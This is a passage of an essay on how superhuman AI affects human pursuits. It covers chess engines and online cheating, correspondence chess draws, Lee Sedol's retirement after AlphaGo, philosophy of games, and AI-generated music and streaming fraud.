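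Fortnow found that engines had become so good that watching them play each other was no longer fun. Edmonds thinks spectators prefer humans because of their flaws, including the nerves that can make a winning player lose, and because they enjoy rivalries, clashes of style and the ups and downs of a player's form.

Engine games therefore probably take only a tiny share of attention from human ones, even though they cost almost nothing to produce, contain far fewer mistakes and can go on day and night. For each average score in a single research paper, Keren had engines play a million games. But websites don't mix engine games with human ones, so nobody has to search through them to find the world championship. Chess is a good test of whether a superior machine makes people lose interest in human performance, but not of what happens when machine-made items fill the places where people look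 for human ones.

Watching is also a small part of the boom. The 3.9 million hours watched over three months come to 24 minutes for each of Chess.com's average daily users. Most of the growth is in playing, and amateurs have their own reasons to play regardless of what computers can do. Music and film differ from chess because most people who listen or watch never make any themselves.

### What engines gave human chess

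A promising child once needed a professional trainer, Kasparov writes, but can now practice against a top-level engine at home, so countries with few coaches can produce prodigies. Fischer became a grandmaster at fifteen in 1958, and nobody beat that record until 1991. By 2010 players had beaten it another twenty times, and Karjakin had earned the title at twelve. Databases also let anyone find an opponent's games in seconds. Before his 1972 match with Boris Spassky, Fischer had to ask for a file of Spassky's games, which people tracked down and bound into a book.

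Cheap computer practice presumably took some work from trainers. Chess.com said in early 2026 that a million people were already using its new automated coaches. But people still want to learn from human experts. The company's course site, which has many courses by named grandmasters and streamers, had 630,000 active users that quarter, more than double the number a year earlier.

Engines also made chess easier to watch. Few spectators can judge a position between two grandmasters, so broadcasts show an engine's evaluation beside the board. A reading of +0.46 means White is ahead by a little less than half a pawn, and −2.00 means Black has a decisive advantage. The Norwegian programmer Steinar Gunderson, who built a popular website for following Carlsen's games, told Wilkenfeld that television chess in his country depended on having a Norwegian champion and computer analysis.

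ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) describes the official broadcast from Geneva, which combines commentary by three grandmasters with a move predictor, estimates of each player's winning chances and graphics showing how the players use their time. Like a scoreboard in football, the engines make the human contest more valuable to people who couldn't otherwise follow it.

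Chess engines can make the audience less respectful. Edmonds describes weak players who check a phone app and announce in the comments on a live game that a grandmaster has blundered. Finding the right move at the board without the app is much harder.

### What engines took away

The best players now arrive with fifteen or more engine-checked moves prepared for each likely opening. Many avoid sharp attacking openings because players have learned from engines how to defend against them. Edmonds reports a revival of the Berlin Defence, which often leads to an early exchange of queens and has a reputation for dull draws. Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve regular games of their 2018 title match, the first championship in which neither player won a regular game.

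Draws are a doubtful measure of the damage, however. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75 per cent of the games in the 1886 championship match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. It attributes the change to modern players making far fewer mistakes. Wilkenfeld cites an analysis by the data scientist Randy Olson, who found that draws had become up to three times more frequent since 1850 but had declined slightly since about 1990. Most of the rise therefore came before engines were useful to grandmasters.

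The reported loss of variety is harder to measure. If players all study the same engine's recommendations, they may end up with similar openings and strategies. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta et al., 2026) cites professionals who have warned of this, and reports that its own survey of expert players at 18 universities supports the concern. The warnings and the survey are evidence of what players believe, and a comparison of old and new games might show something different.

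Other players describe the opposite effect. Kasparov thinks that engines freed young players from dogma, because those players learned to judge a move by whether it works. The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Wilkenfeld that players now consider far-fetched moves they would once have dismissed. Engines may have led players to examine more ideas but dare to play fewer of them.

Part of the loss is that games may contain fewer of the players' own ideas. Polgár, a famously inventive player, told Wilkenfeld that the computer often showed her ideas to be creative but not necessarily good. Markoš (2026), in *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno*, a column for the Czech magazine *Respekt*, writes that chess players in 2026 hardly look for answers for themselves. If so, part of what spectators admire is now a feat of memory, though few seem to mind enough to stop watching.

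### Correspondence chess, where players may use engines

In correspondence chess, opponents send each other moves and may have days to think about each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to consult engines. Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world championship, describes the result in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won his with no losses and two wins, one of which came from a clerical error.

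The forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics* gives the full results of the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship final, which ran from June 2020 to October 2022. Of its 136 games, 119 (87.5 per cent) were draws. One of the seventeen players lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. The other sixteen drew 116 of the 120 games (97 per cent) they played among themselves.

In the next final, that of the 33rd ICCF World Championship, the players had drawn 55 games by late November 2023. In the TalkChess thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), one forum member said he would not be surprised if the whole event had only one win, caused by someone miscopying the engine's move. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, says around 98 per cent of games in many tournaments are drawn.

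For a time, correspondence players could gain an edge by using engines skilfully. Edwards describes a game in which a respected book recommended castling. Engines of the time also favoured White after that move, but it led to a drawn endgame. He instead found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, which was too far ahead for those engines to recognise. He had other successes of this kind, but engines with neural networks, which learn to judge positions from examples, have made such discoveries very rare. Zou's advice that professionals learn to work with AI would have served a correspondence player well for years, until the software improved enough to make the player's contribution nearly worthless.

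Computer-assisted games are excellent, and probably contain fewer errors than any that people play unaided. But the result depends so little on who is playing that a victory no longer shows much about the winner. This loss of standing, in the sense used earlier, came from good machine moves rather than from a large number of bad ones.

Organisers are trying to make the results meaningful again. In November 2025 Nickel launched a tournament to test whether a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, could separate tied players. A win earns five points and a loss none. A draw normally earns two points each, but a player who finishes with more material on the board gets three and the opponent one. Thirteen strong players entered, ten of them correspondence grandmasters, so people still want to compete.

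One reader commenting on Nickel's article asked why the organisers don't ban computers. Nobody can watch a player at home for two years, so the likely answer, which the reader also gave, is that the organisers could detect cheats only through statistics.

### Cheating online

Chess websites ban engines in games between people, but their players compete from home. Chess.com reported closing 105,232 accounts in October 2025 for breaking its fair-play rules (*Speed Chess Championship Continues As 2026 Approaches*, 2025) and 163,856 in May 2026 (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026).

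These counts are a rough guide to the amount of cheating. They leave out everyone the company hasn't caught, and they count a person several times if he or she opens a new account after each ban. A rise may come from better detection or more players.

Rating refunds give another rough measure of how common cheating is. According to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026), Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts in June, 18 of them belonging to titled players, and refunded 46 million rating points to people who had lost to cheats. A player typically loses about eight points to an evenly rated opponent, so the refunds would cover some 5.8 million games, well under 1 per cent of a month's play. The true share must be higher, but even if it were several times as large, most opponents would still be honest.

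A cheat doesn't need much help. Keren measured the effect of a few strong moves by having Stockfish play itself at a rating of 1500, a level just past beginner, while Stockfish at full strength supplied some of White's moves. In the most effective method, a program estimated at each turn how much a strong move would add to White's expected final score. It intervened only when that gain looked larger than the expected gain from saving the help for later.

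A win counts as 1 point and a draw as 0.5. The last column shows the rating advantage under Elo, the usual rating system, calculated from the average score *p* as 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

| Engine moves given to White | Average score | Equivalent rating advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 10 points |
| One, at a random moment | 0.512 | 8 points |
| Five, at random moments | 0.585 | 60 points |
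| One, well timed | 0.705 | 151 points |
| Two, well timed | 0.822 | 266 points |

One well-timed engine move helps a weak player much more than five at random points in the game. A human cheat would find the timing harder, because Keren's method relies on forecasts of how the weak player will play. Keren also tested weakened engines at only one level, and they may make different mistakes from people. But the results explain why cheating is hard to detect. A player who takes two moves from an engine and finds the other thirty alone leaves very little evidence.

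Online chess players often can't tell whether a person or a computer chose their opponent's moves, which is a form of the hidden-origin problem Akerlof described. Someone who loses to a brilliant sacrifice doesn't know whether to admire it, and an honest player who finds one may face suspicion. Chess.com uses monitoring software called Proctor in prize events and says it has significantly reduced cheating. Daily use has still kept growing. Most casual players have little at stake in a game and can find another opponent within seconds.

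### What protects chess at the board, and whether it would protect a song

Organisers can keep engines out of over-the-board chess, where opponents sit facing each other, because a game happens in one room and lasts a few hours. They had to change the game slightly. When Fischer played Spassky, games unfinished after five hours resumed the next day. Championship players now finish in one sitting, because a player could use an engine overnight to find the best continuation.

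People still try to cheat. In 2015 Gaioz Nigalidze, then champion of Georgia, went to the toilet often during a tournament in Dubai. His opponent could become suspicious only because they were playing in person. Officials found a phone hidden behind toilet roll in a cubicle, and Nigalidze received a three-year ban.

Leading players also have long public records, including ratings based on past results, so a sudden improvement attracts attention. The complexity theorist Ken Regan examines games to find out whether someone playing far above their usual level has had a computer's help.

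The rest of the protection for human chess comes from spectators, who want to know who will win. They can't learn from engine games, however many or however good, whether Gukesh or Sindarov is the better player under pressure. Engine games are very poor substitutes for a title match, so their low price hardly lowers the match's value.

A concert has most of these advantages, because the audience can see the singer, has often followed her for years, and came to hear her. A recorded song has fewer, because its maker can work in private for weeks with any software, in conditions closer to correspondence chess than to a tournament. Publishers have the same difficulty with authors who don't disclose their use of AI. A rule against computer help would also be harder to write for songs. In chess, a single engine move is a clear offence, but people would have to agree on how much help with a melody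 or a lyric makes a song no longer human.

Many listeners don't care who made the music. Someone who puts on piano music while studying is more like a person buying a photo of a handshake than like a chess spectator.

Composing chess problems, which are positions arranged for others to solve, is a small creative art comparable to songwriting. A reader commenting on *Chess is Back* in 2020 said that composers used computers to check for errors and develop positions, and that some people had begun searching databases for promising problems. Composing still needed human input, but software was doing more of the work. Solving had kept its tournaments and world championship, which were easier to reserve for humans than composition was.

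The protection also provides few people with an income. Carlsen won $250,000 for first place at the 2025 Esports World Cup, but nearly all of Chess.com's daily users play with no prospect of being paid. They can keep chess popular without anyone buying their games, whereas a professional songwriter needs buyers.

Films are only partly like chess. Audiences follow actors much as they follow players, and a stunt is more impressive when a person performed it. But hundreds of people make a film, and few viewers know who lit a scene or painted the background. If a studio replaced those people with software and the result looked the same, most of the audience would still see what it had paid for. A taste for human performance would therefore protect the best-known people in a film but few of the others who work on it.

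## Go since AlphaGo, and what playing is worth to the player

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and compete to surround territory. Computers took much longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years, and experts expected them to need at least another decade to match top professionals. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one.

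Lee, who held 18 international titles, lost the first three games to AlphaGo. In the second, AlphaGo made a move that commentators almost unanimously said no human would play. Its engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) quotes him saying that the move changed his mind about AlphaGo and that the program was surely creative. Fortune (2016) reported that after winning the fourth game, he told reporters he would not trade that win for anything in the world.

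The following year AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, who called it "the God of Go", and DeepMind withdrew it from competition. Fortune (2017) predicted that people would keep trying to get better at Go, as they had at chess.

### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee submitted his retirement letter to the Korea Baduk Association (*baduk* is Korean for Go) on 19 November 2019, aged 36, after 24 years as a professional, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). In an interview quoted by CNN (2019), he said that even if frantic effort made him number one, he would not be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". By then he attributed his single win against AlphaGo to a bug in the program.

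He had other reasons besides AlphaGo. Futurism noted that he had already left the Korean professional league over how it handled money, and that he said his nationality kept him out of the Chinese and Japanese leagues.

Lee had spent his youth looking up to a player he thought of as a god, so not being the best doesn't seem enough to explain his retirement, although the interview gives that impression. When he turned professional, the number one was Lee Chang-ho, whom he later described as the AlphaGo of that time. He cried after losing a final to Lee Chang-ho in 2001, beat him two years later, and never felt that he had completely surpassed him. Being worse than Lee Chang-ho had spurred him on, but no amount of work would close the gap with AlphaGo.

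Kim's *Lee Sedol* summarises a 2020 Korean television interview in which Lee said he had learned Go with an academic and artistic approach, and that AI made him question whether it was really that valuable. He said that if he could live his life again, he would still learn the game but would not turn professional. In 2024 he told Google Korea that playing AlphaGo had felt like hitting a tennis ball against a wall, and that learning Go from AI was like looking at the answer sheet (Asia Economy, *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*). That July he told The New York Times that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that his "entire world was collapsing" (reprinted in The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, 2024). He added that people used to be in awe of originality, and that much of that awe had gone.

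The chess boom is evidence that audiences stay when machines overtake the champions, but Lee's retirement suggests that a player can still lose something. His account is the testimony of one man, who had other grievances and gave his fullest explanation after he had left. Kasparov played on for eight years after losing to Deep Blue, and Ke Jie also kept playing after his defeat. But Lee's complaint isn't about crowds or prize money, so it can't be refuted with figures for either.

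### What players learned from the programs

Players who stayed got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and compared it with the estimate for the program's preferred move. The smaller the difference, the better the decision. Human decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also more often made moves that did not appear in earlier records, and these improved the quality of play more than new moves had in the past.

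Professionals could have raised both measures by memorising the programs' moves, because a copied move counts as new the first time a human plays it. The researchers tested for this and found that memorisation could not completely explain the better decisions and was unlikely to explain the novelty, Scientific American reported. The study is still a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed in those years, such as how much professionals played and studied online. Shin and colleagues conclude only that AI "may have improved" human decisions.

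*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared professionals' moves with a Go program's superior choices before and after such programs became publicly available. Afterwards, players made fewer and smaller errors, especially early in the game, when the position is most uncertain. Young players improved more than older ones, and weaker professionals improved more than the strongest.

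Lee takes a different view on that last point. He said in a lecture in July 2026 that AI had widened the gap between the top players and the rest, because the top players use it better (서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026)). Both could be right, since weaker professionals may have gained most in the first years, when everyone was correcting the same opening mistakes, and the best may have pulled away later. Lee's impression is weaker evidence than a count of moves, but the count mostly covers the early years.

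He is thinking particularly of Shin Jinseo, also of South Korea, who has been the world's top-ranked player for several years. Lee compared the difference between the two of them to that between heaven and earth (장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). In July 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games in Seoul against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He started each game with two stones already on the board and had more time to think. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he had these advantages because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. A reader of that article used his own AI to estimate that two stones are worth about 19 points. Shin Jinseo lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, then won the other two, the last by 11½ points (천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*).

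### How popular is Go now?

Go has nothing like Chess.com's quarterly reports, and figures on its players, viewers and sponsors are too limited to show a trend in Korea, China or Japan.

The evidence for Korea is mixed. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) wrote that Go became even more popular there after his match, but he gave no numbers and was writing on the website of the company that built AlphaGo. Two months later, a columnist described Korean Go as stuck in winter despite record results abroad, with public neglect at home and a dispute over plans to cut its government budget to zero (Asia Economy's *Song Hye-kyo's Go, the Lingering Echo Amidst Swirling Pollen*). He gave no numbers either, and did not blame AI. He recalled a brief revival in 2023, when *The Glory*, a television drama whose heroine plays Go, led children to take Go classes and middle-aged people to dig out their old boards.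 A drama also revived interest in chess in 2020, but in Korea the renewed interest in Go faded.

Some sponsors still put money into professional Go ten years after AlphaGo. Star News Korea (2026) reported that the winner of the LG Cup, an international tournament in Korea, received 300 million won (roughly $200,000) in June 2026 and the runner-up 100 million. *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026) reports that a business newspaper and a publisher of mathematics textbooks put on Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo. In March 2026 the streaming company SOOP announced a regular online league with a group of Korean professionals (*SOOP to Host Online Go Tournament*, Financial News, 2026). These examples don't show whether professional Go attracts more or less money than in 2016, which would require comparing figures for the same prizes, audiences and player counts in both years.

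For now, then, the claim that audiences stay loyal to human players rests much more on chess than on Go.

### Why a stronger machine might not matter

Some philosophers have argued that the value of playing never depended on being the best at it or on producing a useful result. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his longer definition, a player aims at a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of achieving this, so a golfer may not walk up and drop the ball in. The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

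On this definition, players have always declined an easier way to reach the goal, and a Go program is one more shortcut to decline. Its strength doesn't change how voluntary or unnecessary the obstacle is. Shin Jinseo seems to treat it this way. After beating KataGo, he said he would like to try again from a less favourable starting position (이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026)). He would have had no reason to ask for a smaller handicap if he had only wanted a win over the machine.

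Suits's definition of a game doesn't explain why playing one is good. In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka argued that the value has two sources. First, the goal and the rules together make success difficult, and Hurka holds that doing difficult things is good in itself. Second, the player's attitude adds value, because a person who accepts the rules for the sake of the challenge is choosing a good activity for the feature that makes it good. Hurka considers games the clearest counterexample to Aristotle's view that an activity aimed at a further goal takes its value from that goal. Whether a ball is in a hole doesn't matter in itself, so any value in golf must come from the process of getting it there.

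Gwen Bradford's account of achievement implies that AlphaGo did not make Go less of an achievement. In *Achievement* (2015), she describes an achievement as a difficult process by which a person competently brings about some result, and she measures difficulty by the effort it takes rather than by comparison with what others can do. An amateur who thinks hard about a Go problem for an hour has made the same effort even if a program can solve it in less than a second. For Bradford, that effort is valuable because it exercises the person's will and reason, and a machine's speed doesn't diminish either.

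Her condition about competence may count against some modern play, though. Competence partly means understanding how one's actions bring about the result. A professional who has memorised twenty of a program's moves without seeing why they work has made a great effort, but understands less of what he is doing than a player who worked out a weaker opening alone. So imitating a stronger machine can reduce a player's achievement, even though the machine's existence does not. 이데일리 reports that Shin Jinseo went back to his own style after losing the first game to KataGo.

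### What a machine can take away

These arguments work for people who want to play, but Lee wanted something more. If he studied Go as a scholar and an artist, part of his aim was to find the best moves and show people something they had never seen. Those are results beyond playing the game, and a machine can achieve them first.

Suits anticipated the problem when he imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need and hold all knowledge. A person who wants to do research there can choose to work out an answer without looking it up, as people do with a crossword. Research then becomes a game. By Hurka's and Bradford's standards, it remains worth doing because it is still difficult. But the answer is already known, so someone who wanted to be the first to discover it can only pretend to do so.

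At the end of the book, the Grasshopper, who has argued that a life of games is ideal, has a vision in which most people cannot bear such a life. They find life worthless unless they believe they are doing something useful, whether feeding a family or formulating a theory of relativity.

A professional is also less free to refuse a program's help than someone solving a crossword. If Shin Jinseo declined to study with programs, he would lose to rivals who did. The rules ban programs during games but not during the months of preparation, when Lee had done what he thought of as creative work.

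Lee's loss was probably not total. AlphaGo did not solve Go, and a program that picks a good move doesn't explain it. Working out why a strange move succeeds and teaching that to others is still a kind of scholarship. But it is closer to interpreting someone else's discoveries than to making one's own, and some people will find it a poor substitute.

Mathematicians had to think about the same exchange in autumn 2026, when AI systems settled several famous open problems. One of OpenAI's systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve a certain logic puzzle. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They had lost the chance to settle the question first, but they could still work on understanding the result.

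More people have a use for new results in mathematics than in Go. Hardly anyone outside Go needs to know the best reply to an opening move, so when a machine finds it, there is little benefit to others to offset what a player like Lee has lost. A theorem can be useful to engineers and other mathematicians even if a machine proves it. A mathematician who mainly wanted the problem solved then has reason to be pleased, and one who loves working on problems can find another, but one who hoped to be remembered for solving that problem has lost the chance for good.

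Writers and painters are less exposed to this loss, because there is no best novel for a machine to find first. Go players can settle an argument about an opening by consulting a stronger program, but even a million machine-made stories do not settle what a writer was trying to find out. She could still lose the sense of doing something new if readers can no longer tell her invention from a machine's, and she could also lose her readers.

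## Music streaming

Music streaming is a closer test of the slop argument than chess or Go. Streaming services put songs that software generated in seconds in the same catalogue as human-made songs and pay for both from the same pool of royalties, whereas chess websites keep engine games separate from human ones.

### How many AI tracks arrive

The longest series of figures comes from Deezer, a French streaming service that began scanning new music for AI in January 2025, when it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By April 2026 it was receiving almost 75,000 a day, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). McEvoy's *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (2025) and Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* give figures for dates in between.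 The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |

Uploads of other music hardly changed, so the AI tracks added to what people were already releasing. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the service received about 90,000 AI tracks a day in June 2026, and that they made up more than half of all uploads on the busiest days. Another Deezer announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), still put the number at nearly 90,000 a day in October. Growth may have slowed, though Deezer sometimes repeats old figures in new announcements.

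Deezer's detector looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound. People usually can't hear these traces, and real recordings rarely contain them. The traces differ between generators, so the detector can often identify which one made a track. Deezer estimates that the detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. At present volumes, it would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag up to nine human ones.

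These error rates come from Deezer, which sells the detector to other companies. The detector may be less accurate on music from a new generator for which Deezer has no examples, although the company says it has made progress on this. It also doesn't usually tag AI-assisted music, in which a person uses AI for only part of the work, so "Other tracks" in the table includes some music made with substantial help from AI.

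A different detector gives a lower figure. SubmitHub, a music-promotion platform, scanned more than a million songs released in July 2026. Ultimate Classic Rock (2026) reports that 23.2 per cent were entirely AI-generated and another 15.3 per cent contained AI elements that people had modified. Apple Music's figure, more than a third of the tracks it receives, falls between the two. The companies may be examining different mixes of music, so the industry-wide share is known only roughly.

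### How few people hear them

Most AI tracks on Deezer are never played, and AI tracks as a whole account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025 the company judged up to 85 per cent of those streams fraudulent, which usually means that bots played the tracks to collect royalties. If 85 per cent is right, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. That share would be higher if fewer of the streams were fraudulent, and lower if Deezer missed some of the bots.

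The pattern at Apple Music is similar. Its vice president Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that fully AI-generated music drew less than 0.5 per cent of listening, according to AppleInsider.

Comparing uploads with listening in this way understates the popularity of AI songs. Every upload is new, while streams include music from past decades, and most new songs by unknown artists get few plays whether or not AI made them. If tracks uploaded since January 2025 attracted a fifth of all streams, for example, AI tracks would account for 0.75 to 2.25 per cent of genuine listening to new music. That would still be far below their share of uploads, but five times their share of all streams.

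### What a human singer loses

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay royalties from a pro-rata pool, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. An artist with 1 per cent of the streams receives 1 per cent of the royalties.

A hypothetical service pays out $1 million for a month with 100 million streams, so each stream is worth one cent. At the top of Deezer's range, 3 million of these streams are of AI tracks, 2.55 million by bots and 0.45 million by people. Deezer found that 8 per cent of all streams in its catalogue were fraudulent in 2025. At that rate, bots account for 8 million streams on this service, of which 5.45 million are of other tracks. The remaining 91.55 million streams are people listening to human-made songs, and one singer has 1 per cent of these.

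| Streams that the service pays for | The singer receives |
|---|---|
| All streams | $9,155 |
| All except bots' plays of AI tracks | $9,395 |
| Only people's plays | $9,951 |
| Only people's plays of human-made songs | $10,000 |

If the service pays for every stream, bots cost the singer about $800. If it excludes the bots' streams, people who choose to listen to AI songs cost her $49, or about half a per cent of her income. At least two-thirds of the bots' streams are of tracks that Deezer doesn't classify as AI, so most of the fraud would remain if AI songs disappeared.

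Deezer removes fraudulent streams before it divides the royalty pool, and says AI music therefore has a minimal effect on human artists' royalties there. The example supports this as long as the company catches nearly all the bots. The number of AI tracks doesn't enter the calculation, so songs that nobody plays take nothing from the pool.

The royalty pool doesn't grow just because the catalogue does. A subscription costs the same whether it gives access to 100 million songs or 200 million. Extra songs bring in money only if they attract subscribers or advertising, or let the service raise its price. Someone who can already hear almost anything is unlikely to pay more for another 90,000 tracks a day.

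Because streaming services pay musicians from a shared pool, AI songs can take money from musicians without taking any of their listeners. For example, a subscriber who used to sleep in silence might now play AI-made piano music for eight hours a night. She listens to human musicians as much as before, but she also plays 160 three-minute AI tracks each night. At one cent per track, that moves $48 a month from the pool to whoever uploaded the piano music, several times the price of a typical subscription. In a bookshop, by contrast, a reader who buys an extra book pays extra for it.

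### Songs that only bots play

Streaming fraud is older than AI music. Fraudsters used to upload a few tracks and have bots play them repeatedly, but an unknown song with a million plays looks suspicious. With AI, they can generate 500 songs and spread the same plays across them, at 2,000 each. McEvoy, writing for the magazine of the World Intellectual Property Organization, reports that prosecutors accused Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, of doing this. Smith pleaded guilty in 2026. The scheme used hundreds of thousands of AI songs and billions of bot streams to bring in more than $8 million, according to the law firm Venable (2026).

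A scheme like this takes money from musicians even if listeners prefer human music, because its songs don't have to compete with theirs for listeners.

The size of the total loss is uncertain. Morgan Hayduk, who runs the fraud-detection company Beatdapp, told McEvoy that each percentage point of the streaming market is worth a couple of hundred million dollars, and put the loss at a billion dollars or more. His value for a percentage point fits the industry's streaming revenue, which passed $20 billion in 2024. A billion-dollar loss would require fraud to capture about 5 per cent of the royalties. Hayduk was responding to Deezer's estimate that 18 per cent of uploads were AI-generated, but a share of uploads doesn't measure how much money the uploaders collect.

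Apple refused to pay for two billion fraudulent streams in 2025, worth around $17 million, according to *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year* (Ross, 2026). RouteNote (2026), a company that distributes music to streaming platforms, says that is less than 0.5 per cent of listening on the service. Deezer's rate of 8 per cent is at least sixteen times as high. Apple and Deezer may define fraud differently or catch different shares of it. Bots may also avoid Apple Music because it has no free version.

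Services can make fraud less profitable even when they can't identify every bot. Deezer pays a much lower rate for a user's streams beyond the first 1,000. An account that starts a new track every 30 seconds for 30 days generates 86,400 streams, worth $864 at the rate in the example. If the limit applies monthly, only the first 1,000 of those streams earn the full rate, and they are worth $10, about the price of a paid account.

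Apple also charges penalties for fraudulent streams. In February 2026 it raised them from between 5 and 25 per cent of the royalties the streams would have earned to between 10 and 50 per cent, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge*. Without a penalty, a fraudster whose streams the service rejects loses only the cost of running the bots and can try again.

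Refusing to pay for fake plays doesn't undo all the harm. McEvoy explains that they also distort recommendations, making real artists harder to find, and spoil the data that musicians use to plan tours.

### AI songs that people chose

Some AI songs do have human audiences. The clearest example is "Rubberz", a synthpop song released by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, which reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. He and his producer denied that it was AI-generated. Another producer, Medasin, then showed that he could easily reproduce its vocal style with the music generator Treblo, and pointed out that the filename of an early audio file included the program's former name. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated…* (2026) adds that Treblo's own detection tool rated the song "very likely Treblo". The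 company's co-founder said someone appeared to have used its model to find a sound that millions of people connected with.

Stereogum's writer called the song terrible, but its chart position shows that a generated song can please a large audience. That is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody wants AI music, although it does not show that the audience wanted a generated song. Fenix Flexin already had a following, the argument over how he had made the song gave it publicity, and some fans presumably believed his denials.

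Other acts have been open about using AI. Xania Monet is a singer invented by Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet who turns her words into R&B songs with the generator Suno. The act has appeared on Billboard charts and has a multimillion-dollar record deal. Another such act, Breaking Rust, has also charted. The ten biggest AI acts have made an estimated $6.1 million on Spotify and YouTube, according to Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* (2026). The estimate comes from Kapwing, which sells AI-powered editing software and may benefit from making AI look lucrative.

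Even so, $6.1 million is about 0.03 per cent of a year's streaming revenue. *What's the state of streaming on the global stage* (A Journal of Musical Things, 2026) summarises a 2026 report by Music Ally, a music-industry news and research company, in which no AI act was among the world's top 7,000 artists. CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, and a consultancy nevertheless estimate that AI will put nearly a quarter of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. If the loss came through streaming alone, genuine listening to AI songs would have to rise from less than half a per cent of the total to about a quarter.

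An average loss of half a per cent can include large losses for a few people. The singer SZA complained of hearing AI covers of Olivia Dean, who had only recently become well known and could not collect the royalties from them. SZA also said this was happening disproportionately to Black music. An AI cover is a much closer substitute for a singer's recording than a random AI song is, so it can take a lot of business from that singer while hardly affecting other musicians.

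### What listeners say and what they can hear

Deezer has twice paid the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries. In 2025 the participants heard two AI songs and one human-made song, and 97 per cent couldn't tell the difference. If passing meant identifying all three correctly, someone who randomly called each song AI one time in five would pass about 3 per cent of the time. The result is therefore what we would expect if nobody could hear a difference and most people assumed that songs were human-made. But three songs are too few to represent AI music as a whole, and the result helps Deezer make the case for its detector.

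The second survey, from November 2026, found more curiosity than enthusiasm about AI music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Among 6,672 people who stream music, 61 per cent would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five percentage points from a year earlier, and 41 per cent would like to filter it out, down from 45 per cent in 2025. Of all 9,000 participants, 80 per cent wanted labels on AI music and 69 per cent thought it threatened musicians' livelihoods.

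Attitudes to AI in music vary widely between countries. In Brazil, 61 per cent agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 per cent overall. In the United States, agreement fell by 17 percentage points in a year, to 37 per cent.

Other research suggests that opinion is turning against AI music. The entertainment data company Luminate surveyed consumers in May and November 2025 and subtracted the share who were uncomfortable with AI in music from the share who were comfortable. The result fell from −13 to −20 per cent, though about a third of people were indifferent, Michigan Public reports. Luminate also found that 44 per cent of American listeners were less likely to be interested in a song if they knew it was AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide. But people often don't know, and their survey answers may poorly predict what they play. Experiments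 that put different labels on the same work can test the effect of this knowledge more directly.

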